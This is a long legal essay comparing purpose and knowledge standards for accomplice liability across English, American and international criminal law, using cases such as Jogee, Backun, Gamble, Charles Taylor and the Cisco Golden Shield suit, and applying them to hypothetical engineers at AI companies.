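English courts speak of intention rather than purpose. For about thirty years before 2016, they applied a rule known as joint enterprise. Under this rule, when two people set out to commit one crime and one went on to commit murder, the other was also guilty of murder if he had foreseen that this might happen. In Jogee, the defendant stood outside a house shouting encouragement while his friend, inside, stabbed a man to death. The jury convicted Jogee of murder after the judge told them it was enough that Jogee realised his friend might use the knife with intent to cause serious harm.

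The UK Supreme Court decided that the law had taken a wrong turn. A jury may infer intention from foresight, which can be strong evidence, but foresight is not a substitute for intention. At a retrial the jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead.

English law has rejected the idea that foreseeing a crime is itself enough, but it doesn't require an accomplice to want the crime to happen. The judges in Jogee said that a person can intend to help someone commit an offence without positively intending that he commit it, and gave an arms supplier as a possible example. A prosecutor would have a much easier case against Ben in England than in Missouri.

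The most disputed version of the purpose standard is in Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, which covers anyone who aids, abets or otherwise assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime". According to the Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator had the purpose of facilitating the commission of the crime*, a legal commentary, the drafters took this from the *Model Penal Code*, a controversial choice because the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had accepted knowledge as sufficient. The commentary concludes that the helper must know and wish that the help will make the crime easier. Someone who helps out of fear, or while hoping that the crime will fail, is not guilty under this provision.

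Most judges at the International Criminal Court have read the purpose requirement in its ordinary sense. In the case of Callixte Mbarushimana, an official of a Rwandan rebel group, a pre-trial chamber said that knowledge was not enough, and several later chambers followed it or saw no need to comment. The exception was the trial of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates for corruptly influencing witnesses, where the judges held that the requirement applied only to the helper's own act of assistance. For the principal's crime, it was enough that the helper knew it would occur in the ordinary course of events.

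An analysis on Rethinking SLIC, a blog about secondary liability for international crimes, argues that this reading makes the word "purpose" redundant, because every arms dealer ships weapons deliberately and intends them to be useful to the buyer. The criticism is convincing. The judges gave almost no reasons for their view, which was never tested on appeal.

The same analysis describes a compromise offered by the legal scholar Thomas Weigend. An arms trader who sells to a dictator must have the purpose of facilitating the dictator's use of armed force, but he only needs to know, not want, that the force will fall on unarmed civilians. On this view Ben would probably meet the purpose requirement, because the whole point of his adaptation is to help the customer find and detain people, and he knows that the detentions are unlawful. He could say that he doesn't care whether anyone uses the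 tool after he delivers it, but Weigend's arms trader could say the same about the weapons after he is paid. The choice of reading matters less in practice because Article 25(3)(d), the Rome Statute's separate rule on group crimes, can be satisfied by knowledge.

### How courts infer purpose from conduct

Defendants rarely announce that they want a crime to succeed, so juries have to work it out from what they did. In People v. Lauria (1967), a Californian court set out how they could do this. Lauria ran a telephone answering service that he knew some prostitutes used for their business, and prosecutors charged him with conspiring with them. The court thought that a jury could infer a supplier's intent if he had a special stake in the crime, for example because he charged criminals inflated prices, or if his goods had no legitimate use. A jury could also infer it if his sales to criminals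 were out of proportion to any lawful demand or made up a large part of his business. None of this was true of Lauria, and the court ruled in his favour.

Prostitution was a minor offence, and the court suggested that a supplier's knowledge might be enough for serious crimes. Girgis (2013), in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, quotes its examples of an answering service whose owner knows that customers are using it to extort ransoms, distribute heroin or pass counterfeit money. The suggestion is sensible, but it makes the standard depend on the gravity of the crime, so the purpose rule protects suppliers least where the punishment is heaviest. By the same reasoning, knowledge might be enough for a supplier who helps detain people because of their ethnicity, which is a good deal worse than passing counterfeit money.

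In Direct Sales v. United States (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold morphine to a doctor who supplied addicts. According to the text on Justia, the company sold by mail order, offered discounts of fifty per cent on narcotics and "pushed" large orders. That distinguished it from the sellers in Falcone, who supplied sugar, which anyone may buy and which needs no promotion. A company that urges a small-town doctor to buy large quantities of a restricted drug has acted to expand his illegal trade.

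More recent cases about companies have depended on similar facts. Just Security compares the prosecutions of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, and FedEx, which delivered drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Backpage's managers were charged with facilitating prostitution, under a statute whose intent requirement is much like the one for accomplices. Two pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. Prosecutors indicted FedEx in 2014 but dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that they could prove intent. FedEx's rival UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

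Both companies had warnings, but Just Security distinguishes them by how they helped. Backpage's staff edited advertisements to remove explicit references to sex for money, and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. This detailed help was useful only to people advertising something illegal. FedEx carried the pharmacies' parcels just as it carried everyone else's. The companies' strategies also differed. Backpage went after the prostitution market when its competitor Craigslist left it, while illegal pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's business.

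These tests suit companies better than individual employees. An engineer may write a feature without knowing that a manager ordered it to attract criminals, and the company's strategy would then be no evidence of what she intended. But often a particular person provides the detailed help. The Backpage employee who rewrote an advertisement knew why it needed rewriting, and an engineer who tunes a model to recognise members of a minority may also know why she was asked to do it.

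### People who only write code

In August 2025 a Manhattan jury tried to apply some of these ideas to Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, software that pools and mixes cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. Thieves, including North Korean hackers, used it to launder money, while other people used it only for privacy. The jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions.

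A defendant can commit the unlicensed-business offence by transmitting money he knows to be the proceeds of crime, whether or not he wants the thieves to get away with it. So the mixed verdict doesn't show the jury thought Storm shared the hackers' aims. He asked the judge to set aside the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a second trial on the two undecided charges.

Later in August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, told a cryptocurrency audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He said the law was technology neutral and that developers of neutral tools should generally not be responsible when other people misuse them. He also said that someone who contributes code to an open-source project is not liable unless she specifically intends to assist a crime or joins a conspiracy. Just Security takes the speech as a sign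 that the department is unlikely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent.

The speech is only partly reassuring, because it describes how federal prosecutors intend to use their discretion. They can change those plans, and the speech doesn't bind state officials such as Florida's attorney general. Calling a tool neutral doesn't settle much either. Tornado Cash is neutral in that anyone can use it, but its purpose is to make money hard to trace, which is more useful to a thief than to most people. A general language model is more neutral than Tornado Cash, but Ben's adapted version is less neutral than the general one.

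### The argument for requiring purpose

The argument for requiring purpose starts from ordinary work and from a concern Kadish weighed about people who supply lawful goods and favours. Girgis describes most of us as part of a web of social influence that may include many minor offences. If knowledge were enough, a cashier would have to refuse service to a suspicious customer or risk conviction for what the customer did next. Hand had the same concern about prosecutions, because a broad conspiracy rule lets the state sweep up everyone who did business with the main offenders.

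Defenders also appeal to fair warning, the principle that a person should be able to tell beforehand whether she is about to commit a crime. She knows her own aims better than she knows other people's plans, so a rule based on her aims should be easier to follow.

The last premise concerns the helper's own will. A helper convicted of burglary is held answerable for the burglary itself, so she needs some connection to it that makes her answerable. Wanting it to succeed is one such connection. Girgis explains that a person who intends something is ready to pursue it by other means if the first fails. If Cassius hands Brutus a knife because he wants Caesar dead, and the knife turns out to be blunt, Cassius will look for a sword. The cashier who sells a hammer to a burglar won't go looking for a crowbar when the hammer breaks. On the individualist view that Kadish described, the crime belongs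 to Cassius in a way that it doesn't belong to the cashier.

If all this is right, the law should convict as accomplices only helpers who make the crime their own by wanting it to succeed, and leave other helpers to lesser offences, civil suits and moral criticism.

The premise about fair warning is the weakest. It works well against a recklessness rule, which would require people to guess what a jury would later think of a risk, but it has little force against a knowledge rule, because a person who knows her customer is a burglar already has fair warning. The way courts prove purpose also undermines the premise, since Lauria could not have predicted with any confidence what share of criminal customers would be too high.

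The premise about ordinary work is much stronger, but it doesn't support a purpose rule for everyone. Hurd and Moore propose abolishing the special purpose requirement, so that an accomplice needs only the state of mind that the crime requires of a principal. To avoid convicting ordinary traders, they would add a "shopkeeper's privilege", a defence that doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. They note that the legal scholar George Fletcher had made a related suggestion, to treat a supplier who just continues her regular sales as if she had merely failed to act.

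We want sellers to be free to serve customers without interrogating them, and a privilege for ordinary trade protects that freedom more directly than a purpose rule does. A purpose rule also protects the indifferent friend who draws a map of the bank vault, although he isn't in trade and deterring him would harm no useful commerce. The privilege would probably protect an engineer who improves a general product, but it is hard to see how it could protect one who customises a product for a known crime.

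One objection to the premise about the helper's will is that indifference is sometimes as bad as desire. If a chemist sells poison to a man he knows is about to kill his own children, and doesn't care, the murder isn't the chemist's purpose, but few people would think much better of him for that. This doesn't prove that he is a murderer, but it does suggest that wanting the crime is only one way of being closely connected to it.

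### Girgis and the driver paid in advance

Girgis accepts that knowledge is too broad a standard, but thinks purpose is too narrow. His main example is a getaway driver who takes his whole fee in advance. The driver keeps the money whether or not the burglary succeeds, so he has no reason to want it to. On the desire reading he isn't an accomplice, though nearly everyone would call him one, and his guilt shouldn't depend on when he gets paid. Under Kagan's choice reading, which came a year later, he would be guilty because he actively takes part knowing what the scheme is. But that reading stipulates that such a person intends the crime, and it leaves open why the cashier, who knows just as much, should be treated differently.

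The philosopher Gideon Yaffe tried to find a standard between purpose and knowledge. On his account, an intention normally disposes a person to pursue what she intends, and also stops her from constantly reconsidering the decision because of facts she has already weighed. Yaffe proposed that an accomplice's intention need only do the second. The driver would have settled on driving and on the burglary that comes with it, without being disposed to promote the burglary. Girgis replies that it makes little sense to intend something that one is not at all disposed to promote.

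Girgis argues that liability should depend on the helper's attitude to the principal's plan, rather than to the crime, as the law has assumed. The driver needs the burglar to keep intending the burglary, because otherwise nobody would want a getaway. If the burglar lost his nerve a few days before, the driver would try to change his mind in order to keep the fee, whereas the cashier wouldn't bother. Girgis would convict a helper who intends that the principal form or keep an intention to commit the crime, unless the helper expects or intends the crime to fail. This exception protects someone who encourages a serial killer to make one more attempt so that waiting guards can catch him.

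A critic might say that the cashier also needs his customer to have a plan, or there would be no sale. Girgis answers that hammers have many lawful uses, so the cashier needs only that the customer want a hammer for something, whereas hardly anyone books a secret getaway for an innocent reason. This seems right, and it brings his test close to the factors in Lauria. But the test may still depend on the terms of payment, which is a harder problem. If the fee isn't refundable, the driver has no financial reason to encourage a wavering burglar once he has the cash. Girgis could reply that the driver supported the plan while negotiating the fee, but that reply would be hard to apply to a driver who joined late and took his money at once.

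Hurd and Moore doubt that the proposal changes much, since a person who wants somebody to intend a crime usually wants him to succeed as well. They regard Girgis's central case as rare, which may be true of burglary but is less obviously true of paid employment. Ben's project exists because the customer means to detain people. If the customer dropped that plan, the contract might end, so Ben could hope the customer keeps it even though he gains nothing from the detentions themselves. If the customer would buy the same tool for lawful police work, Ben doesn't need a criminal plan and looks more like the cashier.

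Girgis's test also covers crimes of recklessness, so it would catch a passenger who urges a friend to race through town, if she is aware that someone could die, even though she doesn't want anyone to. Asha doesn't want anyone to die either, but her job depends on the company's intention to keep training powerful models, and she may be glad when its leaders don't back down.

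## Knowledge: helping while aware of the wrong

Under a knowledge standard, a helper is guilty if she is aware that her help assists the crime. Washington State has this rule for accomplices, and most international tribunals have applied it to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Ben knows what his customer plans and that the adapted model will make it easier, so a prosecutor who had to prove only knowledge would have little trouble convicting him. It wouldn't matter whether he welcomes the detentions, regrets them or doesn't care about them.

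Judges agree much less about what she must be aware of. A driver may know that her passenger is about to rob a particular shop, know that he will use the car for a robbery but not where or when, or only think it likely that he will rob somebody. Courts that say they require knowledge have at various times treated each as enough.

### Knowing the crime, or the kind of crime

In 1959 the English Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the conviction of Bainbridge, who had bought oxygen-cutting equipment that burglars used six weeks later to get into a bank. He admitted suspecting that the men he bought it for were up to something illegal, but said he thought they wanted to break up stolen goods. The court held that such a suspicion isn't enough to convict, but that a helper needn't know the date or the address as long as he knows that the principal intends a crime of the type that follows.

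The House of Lords went a little further in 1978. James Maxwell, who belonged to a loyalist paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, drove ahead of a carload of men to guide them to a pub. He knew they meant to attack it, but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire. They used a bomb, and the Lords held that he was guilty because a bombing was one of the crimes he thought they might commit.

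Neither case covers the position of frontier lab employees. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular chatbots, so an engineer can be practically certain that somebody will commit fraud with one this month. If knowing the type of crime were enough, she would be a knowing helper, and so would every engineer at a telephone company. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls this kind of certainty statistical knowledge, and courts rarely treat it as equivalent to knowing about an identifiable person's plan. One reason is that the engineer doesn't know who the fraudster is, so she could stop helping him only by withdrawing the product from everyone, whereas Ben could refuse a single customer.

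### Sellers who could have refused

American courts have long disagreed about sellers who know that a buyer will use their goods for wrongdoing. In 1870 the US Supreme Court refused to enforce debts arising from the sale of supplies for the Confederate army. The justices said the seller could not rely on the "nice metaphysical distinction" between knowing that the goods would aid a rebellion and selling them for that purpose. That was a civil case; Learned Hand later insisted on the same distinction in criminal cases.

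In *Backun v. United States* (1940), Judge John Parker replied to Hand within months of the Falcone decision about the sugar sellers. Backun had sold silverware, some of it stolen, to Zucker in New York, and police arrested Zucker with it at a pawnshop in North Carolina. Zucker testified that he had paid $1,400, partly on credit, and that Backun knew he would take the silver south, where pawnbrokers would buy second-hand pieces that nobody in New York wanted. Moving stolen goods worth $5,000 or more between states was a federal crime. Backun had not moved the silver himself, so prosecutors had to show that he was responsible for Zucker moving it.

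Parker, writing for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, the Carolinas and neighbouring states, reasoned that someone who gives a felon the means to commit a crime, knowing what they are for, is plainly guilty, and that charging for them makes him no less so. A man who sells a gun to a customer he knows is buying it for a murder would hardly escape conviction by proving that he charged full price. Parker also rejected the idea that the seller must have a stake in the crime. The seller's "will assents to its commission", he wrote, because he could have refused to sell.

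That last step is the weakest. It treats every knowing helper who could have refused as a willing one, which removes the difference between purpose and knowledge without arguing that the difference is unimportant. Parker didn't need to go so far, either. He acknowledged that Backun was more than a mere seller, since Backun wanted to sell to Zucker because Zucker would carry the silver away, and on that evidence Hand would probably have convicted him too. The court still set the conviction aside, because prosecutors had not shown that the stolen pieces were worth $5,000. Parker was also writing only about felonies, which he thought every citizen had a moral obligation to prevent if possible.

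In National Coal Board v Gamble (1959), an English court applied much the same reasoning to a minor offence and a man doing routine work. A lorry driver collected coal from a colliery and drove onto the weighbridge, where the clerk told him that he was nearly four tons over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the clerk gave him the ticket that completed the sale. Prosecutors charged the Board, as the clerk's employer, with aiding the use of an overloaded lorry on the road. Two of the three judges upheld the conviction. The coal still belonged to the Board until the clerk handed over the ticket, so he could have kept it.

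Lord Devlin, then a trial judge, wrote that someone indifferent to the result can still be an accomplice. His example was also a gun seller, who doesn't mind whether the victim lives or dies and cares only about his profit. The dissenting judge, Slade, thought that prosecutors had to prove an intention to encourage the offence, and that handing over a ticket didn't prove it.

The case is uncomfortable because it seems right about the gun seller but harsh on the clerk. The clerk hadn't sought the information. His job was to read the scale, and once he had done that and spoken to the driver, he knew everything the majority's rule required. The majority's reasoning would have covered the clerk himself, although nobody charged him.

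### Separate offences for knowing helpers

Herbert Wechsler wanted the *Model Penal Code* to punish the gun seller but not people whose help was slight. His rejected draft would have made someone an accomplice if she knew that another person was committing or meant to commit a crime and knowingly gave help that substantially facilitated it. He argued that the law has every reason to discourage people from knowingly helping with crimes without justification, and that innocent people are safe if the prosecutor must prove the helper knew both about the crime and that she was helping.

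The Code's commentary lists the kinds of people whose guilt depended on the vote, including a landlord who knows that his tenant will run a brothel, a telephone company that knows bookmakers are using its lines, a farm boy who clears the ground for an illegal still, and an employee who, in the ordinary course of his job, puts through a shipment he knows is illegal. Wechsler thought that the word "substantially" would protect the minor figures. His opponents replied that a section applying to every crime in the Code ought to be narrow, because otherwise it would cover people who shouldn't be convicted. The Code's gun seller therefore goes free unless a jury infers that he wanted the murder.

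New York's legislators dealt with the gap by creating a lesser crime, criminal facilitation. A person commits the basic offence if she believes she is probably aiding someone who intends a crime, she gives him the means or opportunity to commit it, and her help in fact aids him in committing a felony. It is usually a misdemeanour, punishable by less than a year in jail. The penalty is much greater if the principal intended one of the gravest felonies, such as murder.

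Criminal facilitation in New York requires only a belief that something is probable, which falls well short of the practical certainty needed for knowledge. It also carries a lower penalty and a less serious name. A woman who sells a burglar his ladder, thinking that he is probably a burglar, is guilty of criminal facilitation, not burglary. The separate name answers Kaiserman's complaint about labels better than adjusting the sentence does. New York's conduct element is also stricter than England's, because the help must actually have contributed to the crime.

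England also has separate offences under Part 2 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, in force since October 2008. Section 45 covers a person who does something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, believing that the offence will be committed and that her act will encourage or assist it. She needn't want the offence to be committed. Section 46 covers someone who believes that one of several offences will be committed but doesn't know which, as Maxwell did.

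A helper can commit these offences even if the principal never commits the crime. Under English law, Stewart's friend who posted a crowbar to a prisoner would commit one as soon as he posted it, if he believed the prisoner would use it to escape, and the prisoner's death would make no difference. If Ben's customer were planning kidnappings, Ben could be guilty even if the police arrested the customer before anyone was detained. The maximum sentence is generally the same as for the offence the helper expected. For murder the maximum is life, but a judge can give a minor helper less, whereas an accomplice to murder must receive a life sentence.

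A defendant can escape conviction by proving that she acted reasonably in the circumstances as she knew them, or as she reasonably believed them to be. The court must consider how serious the expected offence was, what purpose she says she had, and any authority she claims to have been acting under. The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reform, had recommended such a defence with ordinary people in mind. Its examples included a check-out assistant in a DIY shop who sells spray paint to a man she believes will use it for vandalism, and a motorist who moves over to let a speeding driver pass.

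English law convicts the knowing helper unless she can justify herself, while New York law convicts her of a lesser offence. The English defence is closer to how people judge such cases morally, because it depends on why she helped and what was at stake. But the defendant has to prove it, and she can't be sure beforehand what a jury will find reasonable. An engineer who believed her work would help with a crime but stayed on the project to limit the damage could argue under section 50 that this was reasonable. She wouldn't need that argument in Missouri, and it wouldn't directly answer the charge in Washington.

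### Refusing to find out

If knowledge is the test, people have a reason not to know. Judges have responded by letting wilful blindness take the place of knowledge.

Charles Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He knew the compartment was there but said he didn't know what was in it. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because, it reasoned, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists, and avoids learning the truth in order to have a defence, is as blameworthy as one who knows. Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented, writing that the jury had not been told it must acquit a defendant who actually believed there were no drugs.

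The US Supreme Court gave the doctrine of wilful blindness its usual modern form in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong company had bought a French manufacturer's fryer, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it was a copy. The company said it didn't know about the French firm's patent. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning it. The Court held that the company did both. Kennedy, by now a justice, dissented again and said wilful blindness isn't knowledge. He may be right about the meaning of the word, but that doesn't show that a deliberately ignorant person deserves better treatment than one who knows.

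Both conditions create difficulties in Dana's case. She suspects serious danger and avoids her company's risk reports, but to be wilfully blind she must first think it highly probable that a particular fact is true. Lord Scott said in a 2001 English marine insurance case that the suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". A general feeling that the lab is reckless would not meet that test. But if a colleague had told Dana that the latest report records a failed safeguard that managers have decided to ignore, she would strongly suspect a specific fact that the report would confirm.

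The doctrine also covers only facts that she could have learned. She could have learned from the reports what the company has found and what its managers have been told, but not that a catastrophe will happen, because nobody knows that. So, as with Asha, it matters which wrong a prosecutor has in mind. Avoiding the reports might amount to knowing that the company is exposing people to a grave danger, if the reports contain facts that show this, but it can't amount to knowing that a catastrophe will happen.

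The second condition is that Dana avoided the facts deliberately. She isn't wilfully blind if she skips the reports because they are long and have nothing to do with her job. Asking to come off the mailing list after her colleague's remark looks much more like wilful blindness. Most people who prefer not to know do something in between, such as leaving the email unopened, and judges differ about whether merely failing to look is enough.

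### War crimes and the knowledge rule

The strongest support for the knowledge rule comes from international criminal law. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, surveyed the precedents since the end of the Second World War. In 1946 a British military court convicted the owner of a chemical firm and his deputy of supplying the SS with Zyklon B, a pesticide, knowing that the SS was using it to kill people. An American tribunal later acquitted directors of the chemical company IG Farben on charges concerning poison gas because prosecutors had not proved that they knew what it was for. Neither court asked whether the suppliers wanted the killings to happen.

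The third defendant before the British court was Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior gassing technician. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that if Drosihn had not been in a position to influence the supply of gas or prevent it, no knowledge of its use could make him guilty. The court acquitted him. This is probably the closest the post-war trials come to the case of a rank-and-file engineer, and it shows that knowledge alone was not enough for guilt. It doesn't help every engineer, though. Drosihn worked on fumigation and had no control over sales, whereas Ben is making the thing his customer will use.

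The post-war acquittal of Karl Rasche is harder to reconcile with a knowledge standard. Rasche, a banker, had arranged loans for businesses that he knew were using slave labour. The Second Circuit has read the case as requiring purpose. The Ninth Circuit replies that Rasche's conduct was not enough for guilt, whatever his state of mind, and points out that the same tribunal convicted another banker, Emil Puhl, who had knowingly handled property stolen from concentration camp prisoners. The tribunal compared Rasche's loans with the sale of any other commodity, which suggests that it wanted to protect ordinary trade. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence for a general rule requiring purpose.

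The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took up the knowledge rule in its first trial, of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, in 1997. The following year it tried Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander who had interrogated a woman while another man raped her. The judges concluded from earlier cases that an accomplice must know his actions assist the crime but needn't share the principal's intention. He also needn't know which crime the principal intends, if he is aware that one of several will probably be committed and one of them is. In 1999, the appeal judges in Tadić's case described the requirement more narrowly, as knowledge that the help assists a specific crime. The dispute over specific direction began with the same passage.

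### Charles Taylor and "substantial likelihood"

Charles Taylor, president of Liberia from 1997 to 2003, supplied arms and ammunition to rebels in neighbouring Sierra Leone in return for diamonds mined by forced labourers. The rebels' strategy included terrorising civilians through murder, rape and abduction. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, set up by agreement with the United Nations, convicted him of aiding and abetting these crimes and of planning some of them, and sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

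Taylor's lawyers argued on appeal in 2013 that knowledge was the wrong standard because states had settled on purpose, as the Rome Statute showed. The argument matters because tribunals of this kind apply customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as binding. Just Security's *The Charles Taylor Appeal & The Scope of Accomplice Liability* summarises the appeal judges' answer. They said that the Rome Statute was not meant to be a complete statement of customary law on personal guilt. They also thought it too early to guess how the International Criminal Court would read its own purpose requirement, since another article defines intent in a way that knowledge might satisfy. They confirmed that an accomplice must be aware of the consequences of his acts but need not desire them.

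The Ninth Circuit gives further reasons for not treating the Rome Statute as custom. Under Article 10, the Statute doesn't limit existing or developing rules of international law for other purposes. Participants in the negotiations have described the purpose requirement as a compromise between states that wanted a stricter test and states that preferred knowledge. But the treaty does show that many governments were unwilling to let a permanent court try their own officials for merely knowing assistance. Two other American appeals courts have cautiously concluded from this that purpose is the only standard everyone accepts as sufficient.

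The appeal judges in Taylor's case also held that an accomplice need not know that his help will assist a crime, as long as he is aware of a "substantial likelihood" that it will. According to Just Security, they said that knowing of a mere probability is not enough. This test is hard to apply because in ordinary English something probable is more likely than not, and the judges in Furundžija's case had accepted crimes that would "probably" follow. Nobody has said what percentage counts as a substantial likelihood.

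Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argues that this standard is recklessness under another name. In *More SCSL Hypocrisy Concerning Customary International Law*, published on Opinio Juris, he says that it goes beyond the standards of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals and has no basis in custom. He objects most to the judges' inconsistency. They rejected both specific direction and the principle that accessories should generally receive lighter sentences, either of which would have helped Taylor, because neither had a basis in custom. Heller complains that custom no longer seemed to matter when a rule hurt Taylor.

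The charge of inconsistency is persuasive and serious, because a court shouldn't convict a person under a rule that didn't exist when he acted. Heller's comparison with recklessness is slightly less exact. The word "probably" in Furundžija shows that the earlier judges didn't require certainty either, at least about which crime would follow. A likelihood also sounds higher than a risk, so a helper who thinks there is a 10% chance that a crime will result may be reckless without meeting the Taylor standard. The Taylor standard is harsher in another respect, because a helper who is aware of a substantial likelihood can't argue, as someone accused of recklessness can, that the risk was worth taking. Suppose a relief agency pays a militia for permission to deliver food, and its director knows that the militia will very likely spend some of the money on bullets for its attacks on villages. She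 meets the mental element even though her reasons are excellent.

Little of this affected Taylor himself. His national security adviser briefed him daily, the UN Security Council had condemned the violence, and he stayed in touch with rebel leaders during their attacks. The prosecutors had proved actual knowledge, so the judges could have upheld his conviction without mentioning likelihood.

Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute applies when a group with a common purpose commits a crime. Anyone who intentionally contributes is liable if she aims to further the group's criminal activity or knows that the group intends to commit the crime. The drafters took this rule from a treaty on terrorist bombings. The knowledge test was the basis for the 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. He had helped to obtain and distribute weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro,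 knowing that the attackers meant to kill its civilians. The judges sentenced him to twelve years. They acquitted him of the rape and sexual slavery that men had also committed at Bogoro, because prosecutors had not proved that those crimes were part of the common purpose. General knowledge that a group is violent is therefore not enough under this article.

Article 25(3)(d) would cover Ben if the detentions were part of a persecution serious enough to be a crime against humanity, and if the court had jurisdiction. A government department that rounds up a minority is a group with a common purpose, and Ben knows that purpose.

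### Cisco and the Golden Shield

A lawsuit over the work of engineers at Cisco, an American technology company, recently came close to testing the knowledge rule. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999, sued the company in 2011 over a surveillance system called the Golden Shield. They allege that Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the system, and that Cisco's engineers in San Jose, California, designed, maintained and enlarged it for years. According to the complaint, it identified Falun Gong members from their internet use, and police used its records while torturing them. No court has found these allegations true, because the case never reached trial.

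To show knowledge, the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco's internal files named the campaign against Falun Gong as a purpose of the project, using the Chinese term *douzheng*, which they say refers to persecution and torture. They also alleged that a Cisco software engineer called the campaign a "major purpose" of the software. Shareholders raised concerns about human rights in seven different years between 2002 and 2010, and the US State Department had been reporting on the detention and torture of Falun Gong practitioners since 1999.

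The Ninth Circuit held that knowledge was the correct standard, borrowing the idea of a substantial likelihood from the Sierra Leone court, and found the allegations sufficient under that standard for the suit to proceed. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* notes that the ruling deepened an existing split between the appeals courts. The choice of standard probably did not affect the result, however. The judges said in a footnote that the same allegations would probably show purpose too, because Cisco had tailored its help to the authorities' aims in order to win the contracts.

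The court argued against the Rome Statute's standard partly because nobody had defined "purpose" clearly enough. The criticism is fair, since judges have read the word in several ways, but it is less convincing because the court then adopted "substantial likelihood", which nobody has defined either.

On 23 June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the US Supreme Court ended the plaintiffs' claims without deciding what an accomplice must know. They had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court for certain breaches of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six justices that courts may not create new rights to sue under that statute, so plaintiffs cannot use it to sue for aiding and abetting such breaches. One plaintiff had also sued two executives under a 1991 law on torture, which the Court held doesn't cover people who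 merely aid a torturer. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented from that holding, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026).

Cisco had asked the justices to decide whether mere knowledge is enough, but the Supreme Court left that question out when it agreed in January to hear the case. Sotomayor noted in her dissent that Cisco had not disputed before the Court that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting. The ruling is therefore about who may sue in American courts. It removes the Ninth Circuit's judgment as binding precedent, but it doesn't suggest that the Ninth Circuit was wrong about the mental element.

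An engineer in Ben's position is therefore safer from lawsuits by foreign victims in federal courts, though this gives him no defence to a criminal charge. He might have been fairly safe anyway. The Falun Gong plaintiffs described the engineers' work in detail but sued only the company and two of its executives. The Zyklon B court acquitted the technician, and prosecutors in Gamble charged the Coal Board, not the clerk. Three cases can't establish a rule, and plaintiffs have an obvious reason to sue companies, which are richer than their staff. But the cases do suggest that lawyers who rely on knowledge look first for someone who could have stopped the help.

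### The indifferent helper and the clerk

The most persuasive case for a knowledge rule starts from the victim. Murder is a crime because people's lives matter, and a killer is culpable partly because he gives someone else's life too little weight. Devlin's gun seller and the chemist who sells poison to a murderous father do the same. They show the victim no more respect than a seller who hates the victim and hopes for his death, and it is hard to see why only the seller with a grudge deserves conviction.

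Girgis points out that a helper who wants the crime will look for another weapon if the first one fails, which makes the seller with a grudge more dangerous than the indifferent seller. Defenders of a purpose rule can cite this point, and it supports a heavier sentence for the seller with a grudge, or a separate offence like New York's for the indifferent seller. But it doesn't explain why the indifferent seller should face no punishment.

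A better reply is that a knowledge rule also catches people who are not indifferent. A colleague of Ben's might hate the detention project but stay on it to add a check that would keep some innocent people from being flagged. She knows what the customer will do, so a strict knowledge rule makes her as guilty as Ben. The argument about respect doesn't apply to her, at least if she is right that her check will work and that someone less careful would have replaced her. Her case is a good reason for a defence like the one in the Serious Crime Act, but a weaker reason for a purpose rule, which would acquit Ben too. If she were distressed but her work were no different, her distress would not distinguish her from Ben in any way that mattered to the people detained.

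The main argument against the knowledge rule is that it covers shopkeepers and clerks. Kadish had a similar worry about liability based on suspicion, though a knowledge rule is less intrusive because a shop assistant doesn't have to speculate about her customers. But in large organisations junior staff often learn the most. The weighbridge clerk knew the lorry was overloaded, and the directors of the Coal Board presumably did not. Under a knowledge rule the clerk must refuse to hand over the ticket or risk a conviction, although he has no say in what the Board sells and might lose his job for refusing.

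The rule may also discourage candour. If knowledge makes employees liable, a nervous company has a reason to keep them from finding out, for example by restricting who can read a safety report or by not writing one. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly solves this, because it covers people who avoid the facts but not colleagues who had the facts hidden from them. This would be harmful at a frontier lab, where outsiders and employees both depend on people inside to record the dangers they find. We can only guess how many companies would react this way.

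Defenders of the rule can protect the clerk by requiring substantial help, as Wechsler did, by limiting the rule to felonies, as Parker did, or by allowing a defence of reasonableness, as Parliament did. They can also point out that English shops have traded under Gamble since 1959 with no evident rush to prosecute their assistants. Critics can fairly answer that this may only show restraint by prosecutors, which a clerk can't rely on any more than a programmer can rely on a speech by a Justice Department official.

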